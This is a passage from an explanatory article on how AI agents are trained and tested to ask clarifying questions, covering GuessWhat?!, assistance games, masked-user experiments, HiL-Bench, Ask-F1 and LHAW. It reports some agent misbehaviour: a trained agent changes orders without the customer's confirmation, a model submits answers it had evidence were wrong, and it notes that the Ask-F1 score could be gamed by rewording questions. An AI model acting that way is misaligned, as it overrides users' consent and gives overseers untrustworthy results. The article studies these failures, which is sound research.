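These figures assume that the context contains no information about the hidden variable. If the context is informative, a silent agent's maximum accuracy is the probability of the most likely value in each context, averaged over contexts. Suppose there are only two jackets, and half the customers mention a formal dinner, which makes the black one 90 per cent likely. For the other customers, the two jackets are equally likely. A silent agent can then be right 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 per cent of the time.

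Designers can easily create such leaks by accident. A language model that knows the hidden jacket while writing the customer's first message may hint at it. If each message always comes with the same jacket, the agent can memorise the pairs during repeated training, so the program should reuse each message with different jackets. Designers can check for leaks by training a copy of the agent that cannot ask questions and seeing whether it beats the ceiling. The opening descriptions in Zou and colleagues' medical task evidently revealed a great deal, since the trained agent did nearly as well when every reply read "Unknown".

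The hidden value must also be hard to guess. Designers can ensure this by drawing all values equally often, but the agent then learns frequencies that may not match those of real customers. For example, training might split customers evenly between two jackets when 97 per cent of real customers mean the black one. If the right jacket earns 1, the wrong one loses 1 and a question deducts 0.1, guessing black earns 0.94 on average and asking earns 0.9, so the trained agent would ask too often.

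A question must be able to reveal the hidden value, so the user must know it and reply differently for different values. If the agent can find the value in the customer's basket, it should look there instead of asking. The agent must also have only one attempt at the answer. Otherwise it can keep guessing prices, and a silent agent with five attempts succeeds 25 per cent of the time.

Finally, the value must change which answer earns the reward. If 8 of the 20 jackets cost £60, an agent that always says "£60" is right 40 per cent of the time, even though no single jacket is the right one more than 5 per cent of the time. The ceiling therefore depends on how often the most common answer is correct. If the reward function rewards any price, the hidden variable has no effect and guessing always succeeds.

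### Hidden names, objects and fruit

*e-QRAQ* (2017) describes QRAQ, an early task in which a user tells a short story with some names replaced by placeholders, then asks a question about it. In one example, the agent can't tell whether a placeholder stands for Hannah or Emma. At each point, the agent must either answer or ask what a placeholder stands for, choosing a placeholder whose name would narrow down the possible answers.

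In a simpler story of the same sort, Hannah is in the kitchen, Emma is in the garden, and X picks up an apple. To say where the apple is, the agent needs to know who X is. If both women were in the kitchen, X's name would still be hidden, but the agent wouldn't need to ask. An agent can learn when to ask, as well as how, from a mixture of both kinds of story.

#### GuessWhat?!

*End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (Strub, de Vries and colleagues, 2017) uses the game GuessWhat?!, in which two players look at the same photograph. Only one of them, the oracle, knows which object is the target. The other asks yes/no questions such as "Is it a person?", then sees a list of the objects and picks one.

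Strub and colleagues used about 155,000 games played by people to train one network to ask questions, one to answer them and one to make the final guess. They then froze the answering and guessing networks and trained the questioner further with REINFORCE. The questioner could ask up to eight questions without penalty, and the reward was 1 if the guesser picked the target and 0 otherwise. Strub and colleagues point out that the reward depends on the target, which the questioner doesn't observe. This breaks the assumptions of a Markov decision process, but REINFORCE still works when the agent observes only part of the state.

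People win 84.4 per cent of games, and Strub and colleagues report every score as a percentage of that figure. On new pictures, training raised the score from 45.0 to 62.0, or from about 38 to 52 per cent of games. Beam search, a different way of choosing the questioner's words, raised the original questioner's score to 53.0, so training gained 9 points over that stronger baseline. Beam search also made the original questioner repeat itself. In one game it asked "Is it a ball?" four times and was told "no" each time.

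After training, the questioner stopped after 4.1 questions on average, even though more questions carried no penalty. Strub and colleagues suggest that extra questions confused the guesser. The oracle, which answered the questions, was also wrong 21.5 per cent of the time, so another reply could mislead the guesser. Sometimes the questioner stopped too early, especially when a picture contained many objects of the same type. It had also learned to favour questions about categories and positions, which the oracle was good at answering, though people might be better at answering other questions.

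#### Questions without words

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) hid the goal from one of two simulated agents. In each ten-step game, the agents move around a small grid containing two types of object, only one of which is worth collecting. The "principal" knows which type, but the "assistant" doesn't. They train together on the same reward and can't send messages, so the assistant has to learn the goal by watching the principal move.

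| Who plays | Average reward | Average reward when the principal's moves cost 0.4 each |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Principal and an assistant without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Principal and assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Principal and an assistant that knows the goal | 4.9 | 4.0 |

When moving carried a high penalty, the principal moved once or not at all, and the assistant inferred the goal and did most of the collecting. The assistant could therefore also learn about the goal from the principal standing still.

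In another experiment, each agent could see only the squares next to it, and the principal's moves carried a small penalty. The assistant knew the goal in half of the games, so the principal had a reason not to volunteer information that the assistant might already have. When the assistant didn't know the goal, it learned to move into the principal's view, which worked as a question. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it. No part of the reward was specifically for this exchange. The experiment shows that questions can emerge, but not that they carry over to new tasks, because the agents were trained and tested on the same eight tasks.

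Woodward and colleagues also replaced the principal with people in a version about collecting lemons or plums. Ten participants each played 20 games alone, averaging 3.8, and 20 with a trained assistant, averaging 4.2. Two trained agents averaged 4.6. Some of the remaining gap may come from habits that trained partners share and a person wouldn't know. In an earlier experiment, for example, both agents tended to start by moving in the same direction, and the direction differed from one training run to the next.

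*STaR-GATE* (2024), by Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, later applied the same idea to language models, teaching them to ask clarifying questions. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it as a form of self-improvement and group it with methods that reward useful questions. These methods use tasks in which the request leaves out something that a well-chosen question can recover.

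### Assistance games

In the jacket example, the agent doesn't know which jacket the customer means, but it knows what a good answer would be. In an assistance game, the hidden variable is the user's reward function, which the agent has to maximise without seeing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this framework in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Shah and colleagues compared it with other ways of learning rewards in 2020.

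Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2022), in *Assistance with large language models*, contrast assistance games with the more common two-stage approach, in which designers first learn a reward model from demonstrations or from people's choices between examples, and then train an agent to maximise it. In an assistance game, the agent learns about the reward and acts on it in the same episode. The user's preferences are an unobserved part of the situation, and asking about them is an action like any other.

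Suppose a shop assistant has to recommend a jacket. Half of its customers care about warmth, and the rest care about weight. The jacket that matches a customer's preference is worth +1 to them, and the other is worth −1. A third jacket, fairly warm and fairly light, is worth 0.5 to everybody.

| Action | Customer wants warmth | Customer wants a light jacket | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the warm jacket | +1 | −1 | 0 |
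| Recommend the light jacket | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Recommend the compromise | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask at a cost of 0.1, then recommend the match | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0.9 |

The best silent policy here is to recommend a compromise, which is never a serious mistake. By the same value-of-information calculation as before, the question is worth 0.4 after subtracting the penalty for asking. If the compromise were worth 0.95 to everybody, the assistant should recommend it without asking.

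Krasheninnikov and colleagues report two benefits that Shah and colleagues emphasise. The agent asks only about preferences that matter for the current task, and it tries to keep options open while it is uncertain. In the shop, it wouldn't ask about the customer's favourite colour if every jacket came in the same colours, and it might put both jackets aside until the customer decides.

The assistance game framework assumes that users know what they want, but a customer may not know how much warmth matters until the first cold day. The agent also needs a set of possible reward functions and a probability for each. This keeps it from treating one guess about the user as certain, but the designers can still misspecify the whole set. If every reward function in the set penalizes questions too heavily, uncertainty about which one is correct won't make the agent ask.

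Computation is another obstacle. According to Krasheninnikov and colleagues, by 2022 researchers had demonstrated such agents only in simple grid worlds, using POMDP solvers or deep reinforcement learning. Language models make it easier to represent what a user might want. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues update their agent's beliefs by having a language model score each reply from 0 to 10 against every guess at the user's intent. This inference happens while the agent is in use, so it doesn't depend on the agent having learned to ask in training.

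### Imitating people who ask

Krasheninnikov and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The hidden variable was the question a person meant to ask. They started with AmbigQA, a dataset that pairs each vague question with several clear ones the asker might have meant. Human labellers wrote a clarifying question for each of 611 vague questions, then answered it once for each possible meaning of the vague question, covering 1,771 meanings in total. Each vague question appeared with about three meanings, so the model couldn't just memorize one meaning per question.

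They trained GPT-3 to imitate the human dialogues and 12,311 examples of direct answers to clear questions, without using reinforcement learning. In the test, a second copy of GPT-3 simulated the user. It was given the intended meaning and replied to the clarifying question. An answer counted as correct only if it matched a stored answer exactly.

| Model | Vague questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
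| Only answers directly | 14.0% | 24.4% |
| Chooses whether to ask | 16.1% | 24.2% |
| Same model, forced to answer | 13.4% | 24.4% |
| Same model, forced to ask | 16.6% | 20.5% |
| Chooses, trained on balanced data | 13.1% | 16.7% |

Clarifying questions helped a little, but the model that could ask them was still much less accurate on vague questions than on clear ones. A good clarification should have removed most of that difference. The model failed to ask for clarification on 44.6 per cent of the vague questions, and rarely asked for it on clear ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues blamed the training data, which contained about 20 direct answers for every vague question. When they cut the direct answers to 611, the failure rate fell to 7.1 per cent. Accuracy also fell, perhaps because the model had far fewer correct answers to learn from.

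An imitating model can therefore be largely silent without any reward, because its examples mostly show people answering rather than asking questions. The test's simulated user also gave poor replies. Forcing the model to clarify clear questions lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points, which the researchers took as further evidence of bad replies, though they noted that the model had never trained on clarifying clear questions.

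### Simulated users who answer too well

The user who holds the hidden variable is usually a cooperative simulator that states every detail clearly. Bao and colleagues tested agents that didn't receive some of those details.

The experiment used the same simulator, a language model called gpt-oss-120b. After the simulator wrote each reply, a program replaced each sentence with "[inaudible]" with a probability of 0, 20 or 40 per cent. The program never changed the customer's opening message. Suppose a customer asks to return a water bottle, gives the order number and asks for a refund to the original card. The agent might receive everything except the order number. The simulator's context still contains the full message, with no indication that the agent received only part of it.

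This design leaves the task, the reward and the user's knowledge unchanged. Bao and colleagues had first tried simulators of different sizes, but a smaller simulator was not reliably a weaker user. After four rounds of training, agents did better with the simulator they had trained with, but after eight rounds they no longer did.

The agents were two Qwen3.5 models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on shop returns and orders from τ²-bench and on bookings from ToolWOZ. The table gives the success rates of the larger model.

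| Users in training | Retail, clear users | Retail, 40% masked | Bookings, clear users | Bookings, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Clear | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% masked | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| Mixture of all three | 51.0% | 43.1% | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Masking rises during training | 52.9% | 42.2% | 86.5% | 75.4% |

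Every agent did worse when the program masked its user's replies, and training with masked users brought no reliable improvement. The best score on masked bookings was 77.8 per cent, about 3 points above that of the agent trained with clear users. Three training runs with identical settings differed by as much as 6.1 points, so a gain of 3 could easily be due to chance. The smaller model gained 5.6 points on masked retail tasks after training with 40 per cent masking, which is also within that range. With this much variation, the experiment is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

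#### More questions didn't help

Bao and colleagues then told the agents that the customer's reply might be incomplete and that they should ask for a repeat before acting. With this instruction, the agents asked five times as often after a masked reply. On masked bookings, the untrained model's success rose by 1.9 points and the trained model's fell by 1.2, but both changes were within the noise. Reinforcement learning had raised success by 16.8 points in the same comparison.

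To see what a good question could achieve, they took 150 conversations at a point where masking seemed to have removed something the task needed. They copied each conversation and continued it in several ways.

| Change to the conversation | Gain in reward | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the customer's full reply | 11.0 points | 100% |
| Ask the customer to repeat once | 4.5 points | 41% |
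| Ask whenever something is masked | 1.3 points | 12% |
| Tell the agent which booking details are missing | 1.5 points | 14% |

A later audit found that the program had chosen some of these conversations by mistake. Masking had removed no required booking detail from 39 of them, and another six had partly wrong labels. In the 105 correctly labelled conversations, restoring the reply gained 11.8 points and asking once gained 3.0, so a single question recovered only 25 per cent of the loss. It recovered 94 per cent in the 39 conversations that had lost no required detail. Bao and colleagues suggest that these 39 may have lost preferences or search terms, which the labels didn't cover.

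In the retail tasks, the agent trained with 40 per cent masking already asked about a missing order number, address or similar detail 76 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent of those gaps were filled. Such missing details accounted for only about 1 of the 12.7 points that the agent trained with clear users lost under masking.

Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent's problem is not knowing which requirement is still open, rather than asking too few questions. When they asked the trained models which booking details were missing, the models named 62 to 65 per cent of the missing ones, but also 53 to 58 per cent of those they had already received. This test used the faulty labels, so it is only suggestive. Telling the agent what was missing also helped only a little, which doesn't fit easily with the conclusion. Agents seem to have trouble acting on a missing detail they know about as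 well as noticing it, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix.

#### Bonuses for repair

A reward for asking might teach agents to ask well. Bao and colleagues tested two bonuses, each adding 0.1 to the task reward. One rewarded any attempt to repair a gap, such as asking for missing information. The other rewarded an attempt only if it recovered something that masking had removed. They started with a 4-billion-parameter agent that had trained with clear users and trained it for 40 more steps with one of the bonuses. A control agent had the same extra training without a bonus.

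On 100 new booking tasks, the differences from the control were:

| Test user | Bonus for any repair | Bonus for successful repair |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, 40% masked | +1.4 ± 2.4 | +0.9 ± 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, clear | +0.7 ± 2.7 | +1.8 ± 2.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 40% masked | −0.9 ± 2.0 | −1.4 ± 2.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, clear | +1.3 ± 2.4 | +0.5 ± 2.9 |

The figures are in percentage points with approximate 95 per cent intervals, and all eight intervals include zero. The bonuses didn't change behaviour either. The agents attempted repairs no more often than the control, and the share of conversations that earned a bonus didn't rise during training.

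GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts. The broad bonus gave a different signal from the task reward in 6.6 per cent of groups, and the narrow bonus in 1.9 per cent. Over a third of the broad bonuses went to routine questions that came after the opening message and repaired nothing. Bao and colleagues conclude that a reward for repairs is too sparse to teach a model to make them. They ran each version only once, for 40 steps and with a small bonus, so a larger or better-targeted bonus might still work.

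Rewarding the agent for keeping an accurate written record of what the task needed and what was missing lowered the task reward in training by 6.6 points. Within a group, the record's accuracy was almost unrelated to success, so rewarding it mostly added noise.

#### Comparing similar moments

The approach that worked best uses the written record without grading it. STAGPO (State-Grouped Policy Optimization) has the agent write down, before each action, what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. When several attempts at a task reach the same situation according to these notes, STAGPO compares what happened next:

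step advantage = (discounted final reward − average for that situation) ÷ standard deviation of the task's rewards

It adds this to GRPO's usual advantage. In one constructed example, the agent makes three attempts at booking a restaurant, and in each the day is missing at some point. In two attempts, the agent asks for the day and succeeds. In the third, it tries to book without the day and fails, so its step advantage is (0 − 0.544) ÷ 0.5 = −1.09, on top of the −1 it gets for the failed conversation. Like AREW, the method corrects credit assignment, but it needs no labels for good questions.

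Before reinforcement learning, STAGPO trains the model on 33 of its own successful conversations, which Bao and colleagues call a cold start. These are the success rates on bookings for agents that trained and were tested with 40 per cent masking:

| Method | 2-billion model | 4-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO from the original model | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| GRPO after the cold start | 62.5% | 77.2% |
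| STAGPO after the cold start | 76.8% | 81.5% |

Without the cold start, STAGPO scored 67.1 per cent with the smaller model, below ordinary GRPO. The paper's headline comparison trained agents only with clear users and tested them with masked ones. With the larger model, STAGPO scored 80.8 per cent, 6.2 points above GRPO from the original model. But GRPO scored 80.6 after the same cold start, so nearly all of that gain came from its 33 conversations. Grouping did matter for the smaller model, since an agent that wrote the same notes but trained with ordinary GRPO scored only 60.1 per cent with masked users.

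#### What clear users teach

Training with clear users also taught the larger model to skip a question it had been asking. In the retail tasks, the agent should get the customer's agreement before it changes an order. When masking removed the customer's "yes", the untrained model asked again 74 per cent of the time and went ahead 18 per cent of the time. After training with clear users, it went ahead 78 per cent of the time.

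The reward checked only the final state of the shop's database, not whether the customer had agreed. If customers in these tasks nearly always say yes, agreement is a hidden variable that almost always has the same value, and the agent's best guess is to assume the customer agrees. To teach the agent to wait for an answer, designers would need some customers who say no and a reward that falls if the agent goes ahead anyway.

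Real users may be harder to serve than these masked ones. The agent can see from the "[inaudible]" marker that something is missing, whereas people who leave out a detail give no such sign. They can also be vague, inconsistent or wrong. Bao and colleagues list all of these cases as untested, along with larger models and human users.

### When training misses the better policy

With 20 equally likely jackets, asking has a far higher expected reward than guessing, but training may still not produce an agent that asks. Information self-locking can occur even when the task variable is well hidden, because the agent also has to learn to use the replies.

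A variable that is hard to guess can slow the start of training. Suppose GRPO runs eight attempts at each task and the agent guesses independently every time. With 20 jackets, all eight guesses are wrong in 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent, of groups. The attempts in such a group all get the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from it. If the agent asks a question in one attempt out of a hundred, only about 8 per cent of groups contain a question.

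When the hidden variable has many possible values, a useful question stands out more because most guesses fail. If one attempt asks and succeeds while seven others guess wrong, it gets an advantage of about +2.6, ignoring the question cost. With two jackets, about half the guesses are right, so an attempt that asks and succeeds gets only about +1, the same as every lucky guess. Designers could begin with a few values and add more once the agent asks regularly.

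Training can also start with an agent that already asks questions. Strub and colleagues trained their questioner on human games first because it had nearly 5,000 words to choose from, too many for it to find sensible questions at random. A good start doesn't remove the ordinary instability of training. In Woodward and colleagues' fruit-collecting task, the goal was hidden and the shared reward was correct, but 64 per cent of training runs failed with the more stable of two algorithms and 75 per cent failed with the other.

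## Testing whether an agent asks when it needs to

Neither an agent's success rate nor how often it asks shows whether it asks when it needs to, though a developer who suspects that the agent has gone silent will probably check both. Suppose 100 customers ask about a jacket, and 30 of their requests could refer to either of two jackets. An agent that never asks gets the 70 clear requests right and about half of the others, so it succeeds about 85 times. An agent that asks whenever it should but sometimes misreads the catalogue could have the same success rate.

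Counting questions doesn't help much either. One agent might ask 30 questions, all about the ambiguous requests, and get everything right. Another might ask 30 questions about clear requests, guess at the ambiguous ones and succeed 85 times, which is no better than an agent that never asks.

A test that can expose a silent policy needs four things:

- *Tasks that an agent can't do without an answer.* If agents often pass by guessing, the test can't separate luck from asking. Replacing every reply with "Unknown", as Zou and colleagues did, is one way to check.
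- *The same tasks with every fact supplied.* An agent that fails these can't do the work at all, so its failures aren't evidence about its questions.
- *A user who knows the missing facts,* and a record of which question asked for which fact.
- *Tasks that need no question.* Without them, an agent that asks every time looks as good as one that asks only when it should.

### HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with the first three. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, and they released the test in April 2026. Half of its 300 tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent has to change the code of a real software project. The other half come from BIRD, where an agent turns a question in English into an SQL database query.

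Annotators took tasks that strong models could already do and built three to five "blockers" into each, for a total of 1,131 blockers. In about 42 per cent of them, a fact is missing, as when a question about "quick pit stops" doesn't define "quick". Another 36 per cent are ambiguities, such as "countries in the Middle East", since people differ on which countries to include. The rest are contradictions, such as a request for figures on schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

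The rules for blockers resemble the conditions for a hidden task variable. Annotators couldn't use common defaults, such as three retries, because an experienced programmer would guess them. The answer to one blocker also couldn't reveal the answer to another.

Trinh and colleagues then checked the tasks on reference models. They required a pass rate of at most 5 per cent when the models could not ask questions, and a rate close to 90 per cent from at least one model when it was given all the answers.

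During the test, the agent can call a tool named ask_human. The tool uses a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to compare the agent's question with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns that blocker's stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". A question that covers several blockers gets at most one answer, and a very general question gets none.

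Most blockers only become apparent once the agent has started work. On database requests, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 per cent of the blockers when it could inspect the database, but 11 per cent when it could only read the request and ask questions. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the information it needs.

### Ask-F1

Besides the pass rate, Trinh and colleagues report a score for the questions themselves. *Precision* is the share of an agent's questions that target a blocker. *Recall* is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 combines them:

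Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the paper's example, a task has five blockers, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Recall is 80 per cent and precision is 8 per cent, so Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5 per cent. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with four questions would score 89 per cent.

If each resolved blocker takes exactly one useful question, the formula becomes

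Ask-F1 = 2 × blockers resolved ÷ (questions asked + blockers in the task)

This form shows how heavily the score penalizes questions. One more question raises the score on average only if its chance of resolving a new blocker is above half the current score. For the agent with 50 questions, that threshold is about 7 per cent. An agent that has resolved three of four blockers with three questions already scores 86 per cent, so to maximize its score it should stop unless its next question has at least a 43 per cent chance of resolving the fourth. But it will fail the task without the fourth answer, so it should keep asking if the goal is to pass.

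Ask-F1 can rank a failing agent above a successful one. On a task with five blockers, an agent that asks one good question scores 33 per cent but can't pass, while an agent that resolves all five blockers with 50 questions can pass but scores 18 per cent.

An agent could raise its Ask-F1 by repeating questions, because any question that targets a blocker counts as relevant, even if the agent has already resolved that blocker. Trinh and colleagues write that the score's structure prevents gaming by asking masses of questions, but it punishes only irrelevant ones. The agent with 50 questions could reword a successful one 50 more times and raise its precision to 54 per cent and its Ask-F1 to 64 per cent. The tested models don't seem to have done this, since the number of relevant questions they asked per task almost exactly matches the number of blockers they resolved.

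### What the first models did

Trinh and colleagues tested four models. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts is correct.

| Tasks | Model | Passes with all facts | Passes when it must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
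| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| Coding | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

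The best pass rates in the paper's running text, 38 per cent for databases and 12 per cent for coding, don't quite match these results. *HiL-Bench*, a post on Scale's website (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), repeats those two figures.

No model was completely silent, but the two GPT models asked far fewer questions than there were blockers (about four per database task and 3.6 per coding task). Counting questions can mislead, because a model can ask many and still leave most blockers unresolved. Claude asked 4.7 questions per coding task, more than it needed, but resolved only about a third of the blockers.

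The fall in pass rates makes the models' questioning look worse than it was, because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. Suppose an agent resolves each blocker 61 per cent of the time, as Claude did with databases, and a task has four. If the chances are independent, an attempt resolves all four 14 per cent of the time, and at least one of three attempts does so 36 per cent of the time. That is close to Claude's actual pass rate, so moderately good questioning is enough to explain such a large fall.

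Some agents stayed silent even though they seemed to know something was wrong. In 8 of 20 database runs where Claude had pursued the wrong goal, it had evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway, according to a language model that sorted failed runs by cause. The paper's more prominent figure of 45 per cent comes from runs in which Claude had no way to ask.

### Newer models and different instructions

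The gap has narrowed a great deal since April. A later edition of the results gives GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 29 per cent over both kinds of task and Claude Opus 4.7 one of 27 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. By October 2026, the leaderboard of Scale Labs, the company's research arm, had three models far above that:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67 ± 4.17 |
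| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.89 ± 5.12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.32 ± 5.19 |

The leaderboard doesn't name the measure, but these are probably pass rates. An earlier page, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, ranked models that way, and 79.67 per cent corresponds to 239 tasks out of 300. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) lists asking for clarification when needed among the new models' abilities but doesn't describe how Meta trained them to do so. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so practice on similar tasks may account for some of the rise. A pass rate also doesn't show how many questions a model needed. On Scale's earlier page, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both passed about 20 per cent of tasks, with Ask-F1 scores of 30 and 43 per cent.

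How often a model asks also depends on the program that runs it. In the main test, the instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't work out. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding products, which come with their own instructions and tools for asking. The agents rarely used those tools. GPT-5.5 passed 7 per cent of tasks in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code.

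The researchers then added a second tool for asking and much firmer instructions, including the warning "you will fail this task if you do not ask". Codex's average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7, and its pass rate rose to 53 per cent. Claude Code's best pass rate was 15 per cent. A rule against inferring missing details from the existing code had more effect on it than orders to ask.

So GPT-5.5 could already ask useful questions, and much of its silence in Codex came from the default setup. But the warning was true only because every task in the test had blockers. An agent that believed the warning would ask needless questions when a customer's request was complete.

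### The simulated human

A language model decides which questions deserve an answer. When Trinh and colleagues compared its decisions with human annotators' labels, 97 per cent of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91 per cent of the relevant ones. They consider rejecting a good question worse than accepting a bad one, but on these figures the model does the former about three times as often. An agent that asked one good question about each of four blockers would get all four answers only about 69 per cent of the time, assuming the errors were independent. The agent could rephrase a rejected question, but its precision would fall.

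The annotators checked whether questions were relevant, not whether a colleague would reply the way the tool does. Most people would answer both questions in a message that contained two. The tool answers only one, so an agent that combines questions to save a person's time does worse than one that interrupts twice. The tool's answers are also always exact, like those of the clear users in Bao and colleagues' experiments.

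These flaws probably affect the exact scores more than the main result. The judge can reject a good question, but that can't explain why GPT-5.3-Codex asked only one question about a database task with four blockers.

### Training on a version of Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues also used the test to train a model, Qwen3 32B. Ask-F1 is a single number at the end of an episode, which is hard to learn from, so they replaced it with smaller rewards that favour the same behaviour. This is reward shaping, the addition of intermediate rewards to make learning easier. The agent receives:

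- +0.3 for each question that targets a new blocker
- −0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved blocker
- a final reward equal to the share of blockers it found, or nothing if it found none.

The penalty for repeats keeps an agent from gaining reward by rewording a successful question. Trinh and colleagues call the last condition a gate and write that it prevents policies that avoid asking. As printed, the gate has no effect, because an agent that finds no blockers, such as one that never asks, has found a share of zero and would earn 0 without it.

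The size of the other rewards favours asking. In a task with four blockers, a successful question earns 0.3 immediately and adds 0.25 to the final reward, while a failed one loses 0.1. By the threshold given earlier for penalising bad questions, asking beats silence if more than about 15 per cent of questions succeed. A weaker model could fall below that and learn to stay silent. To rule this out, the designers would have to subtract something from the reward when an agent finds no blockers.

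They trained separate copies of the model on 120 database tasks and 120 coding tasks, and tested each kind on 30 others. A chart in *HiL Bench*, the copy of the paper on Scale's website, gives the results:

| Tasks | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Ask-F1 | 18% | 46% |
| Database | Pass rate | 11% | 24% |
| Coding | Ask-F1 | 4% | 21% |
| Coding | Pass rate | 1% | 7% |

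The model was not rewarded for completing the task, so the higher pass rates suggest that it had been failing some tasks because it lacked facts. But with 30 test tasks, the gains amount to about four more passes for databases and two for coding.

Training on code also helped with database tasks, and vice versa. In the chart, Ask-F1 appears to reach 30 per cent on database tasks after training on code, and 12 per cent on coding tasks after training on databases. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, not just to follow habits specific to databases or code.

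Their test can't exclude a simpler explanation. Both kinds of task use the same tool and the same judge, and every task contains at least three blockers. A model could therefore improve on both kinds by learning to always ask several questions and learning what wording the judge accepts. Precision rose along with recall, so the model wasn't merely asking more, but it was never given a task that needed no questions.

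### Tasks where silence is right

This gap affects the whole of HiL-Bench, not just the training. Ask-F1 penalises unnecessary questions only in tasks where other questions are necessary, so it can't show whether an agent would refrain from asking when nothing is missing. Scale could test this with its existing material by giving agents the task versions that supply all the facts and leaving ask_human enabled. Every question in those runs would be unnecessary. Trinh and colleagues report question counts only for the versions with blockers.

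#### LHAW

Another test from Scale AI, released in February 2026, does include tasks that agents can finish without asking. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, had a language model delete one or two details from the instructions for existing tasks. The tasks come from three collections: SWE-Bench Pro for coding, TheAgentCompany for office work and MCP-Atlas for work with outside software tools. They then ran agents several times on each version and sorted the versions by what happened:

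- *Outcome-critical*: every run failed (121 versions).
- *Divergent*: some runs succeeded, but the outcomes varied (94 versions).
- *Benign*: every run reached the same successful result, so the agents could apparently infer the missing detail (70 versions).

If every run failed in the same way, a language model checked whether the deletion had created a different task. If it had, the researchers discarded the case. For example, deleting an age range from a request for a list of users leaves a complete request for all users.

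Each agent then worked on the 285 versions with and without a simulated user who could supply the deleted details. The table shows the share of runs in which each agent asked at least one question, then how many percentage points access to the user added to its pass rate.

| Model | Outside tools | Office work | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73%, +31.0 | 48%, +7.1 | not reported |
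| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%, +32.0 | 79%, +5.9 | 11%, 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, +32.0 | 87%, +6.5 | 81%, +22.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63%, +26.0 | 18%, +4.8 | 12%, +4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%, +21.0 | 32%, +4.2 | 0%, −1.0 |

A model may ask questions often in one kind of work and rarely in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79 per cent of its office runs but only 11 per cent of its coding runs. In coding, GPT-5.2 raised its pass rate from 69 to 91 per cent by asking, so the user had information that Sonnet could have used, even though Sonnet's pass rate without a user, 79 per cent, was the highest of any model.

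GPT-5.2 has the opposite problem and asks when it doesn't need to. It asked in 97 per cent of runs on the tasks with outside tools, although only 20 of the 100 versions were benign. Even if it asked in every run where the missing detail mattered, it must also have asked in at least 85 per cent of the benign runs. HiL-Bench has no tasks that could reveal this unnecessary asking.

Pu and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the gain in pass rate by the total number of questions. With outside tools, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gain 32 points, but GPT-5.2 gains 0.07 points per question and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gains 0.17. As a general measure, this favours agents that rarely ask, because an agent's first few questions tend to be its most useful. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score in the study, 0.24, on office work, where it asked questions in 18 per cent of runs and gained less than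 5 points.

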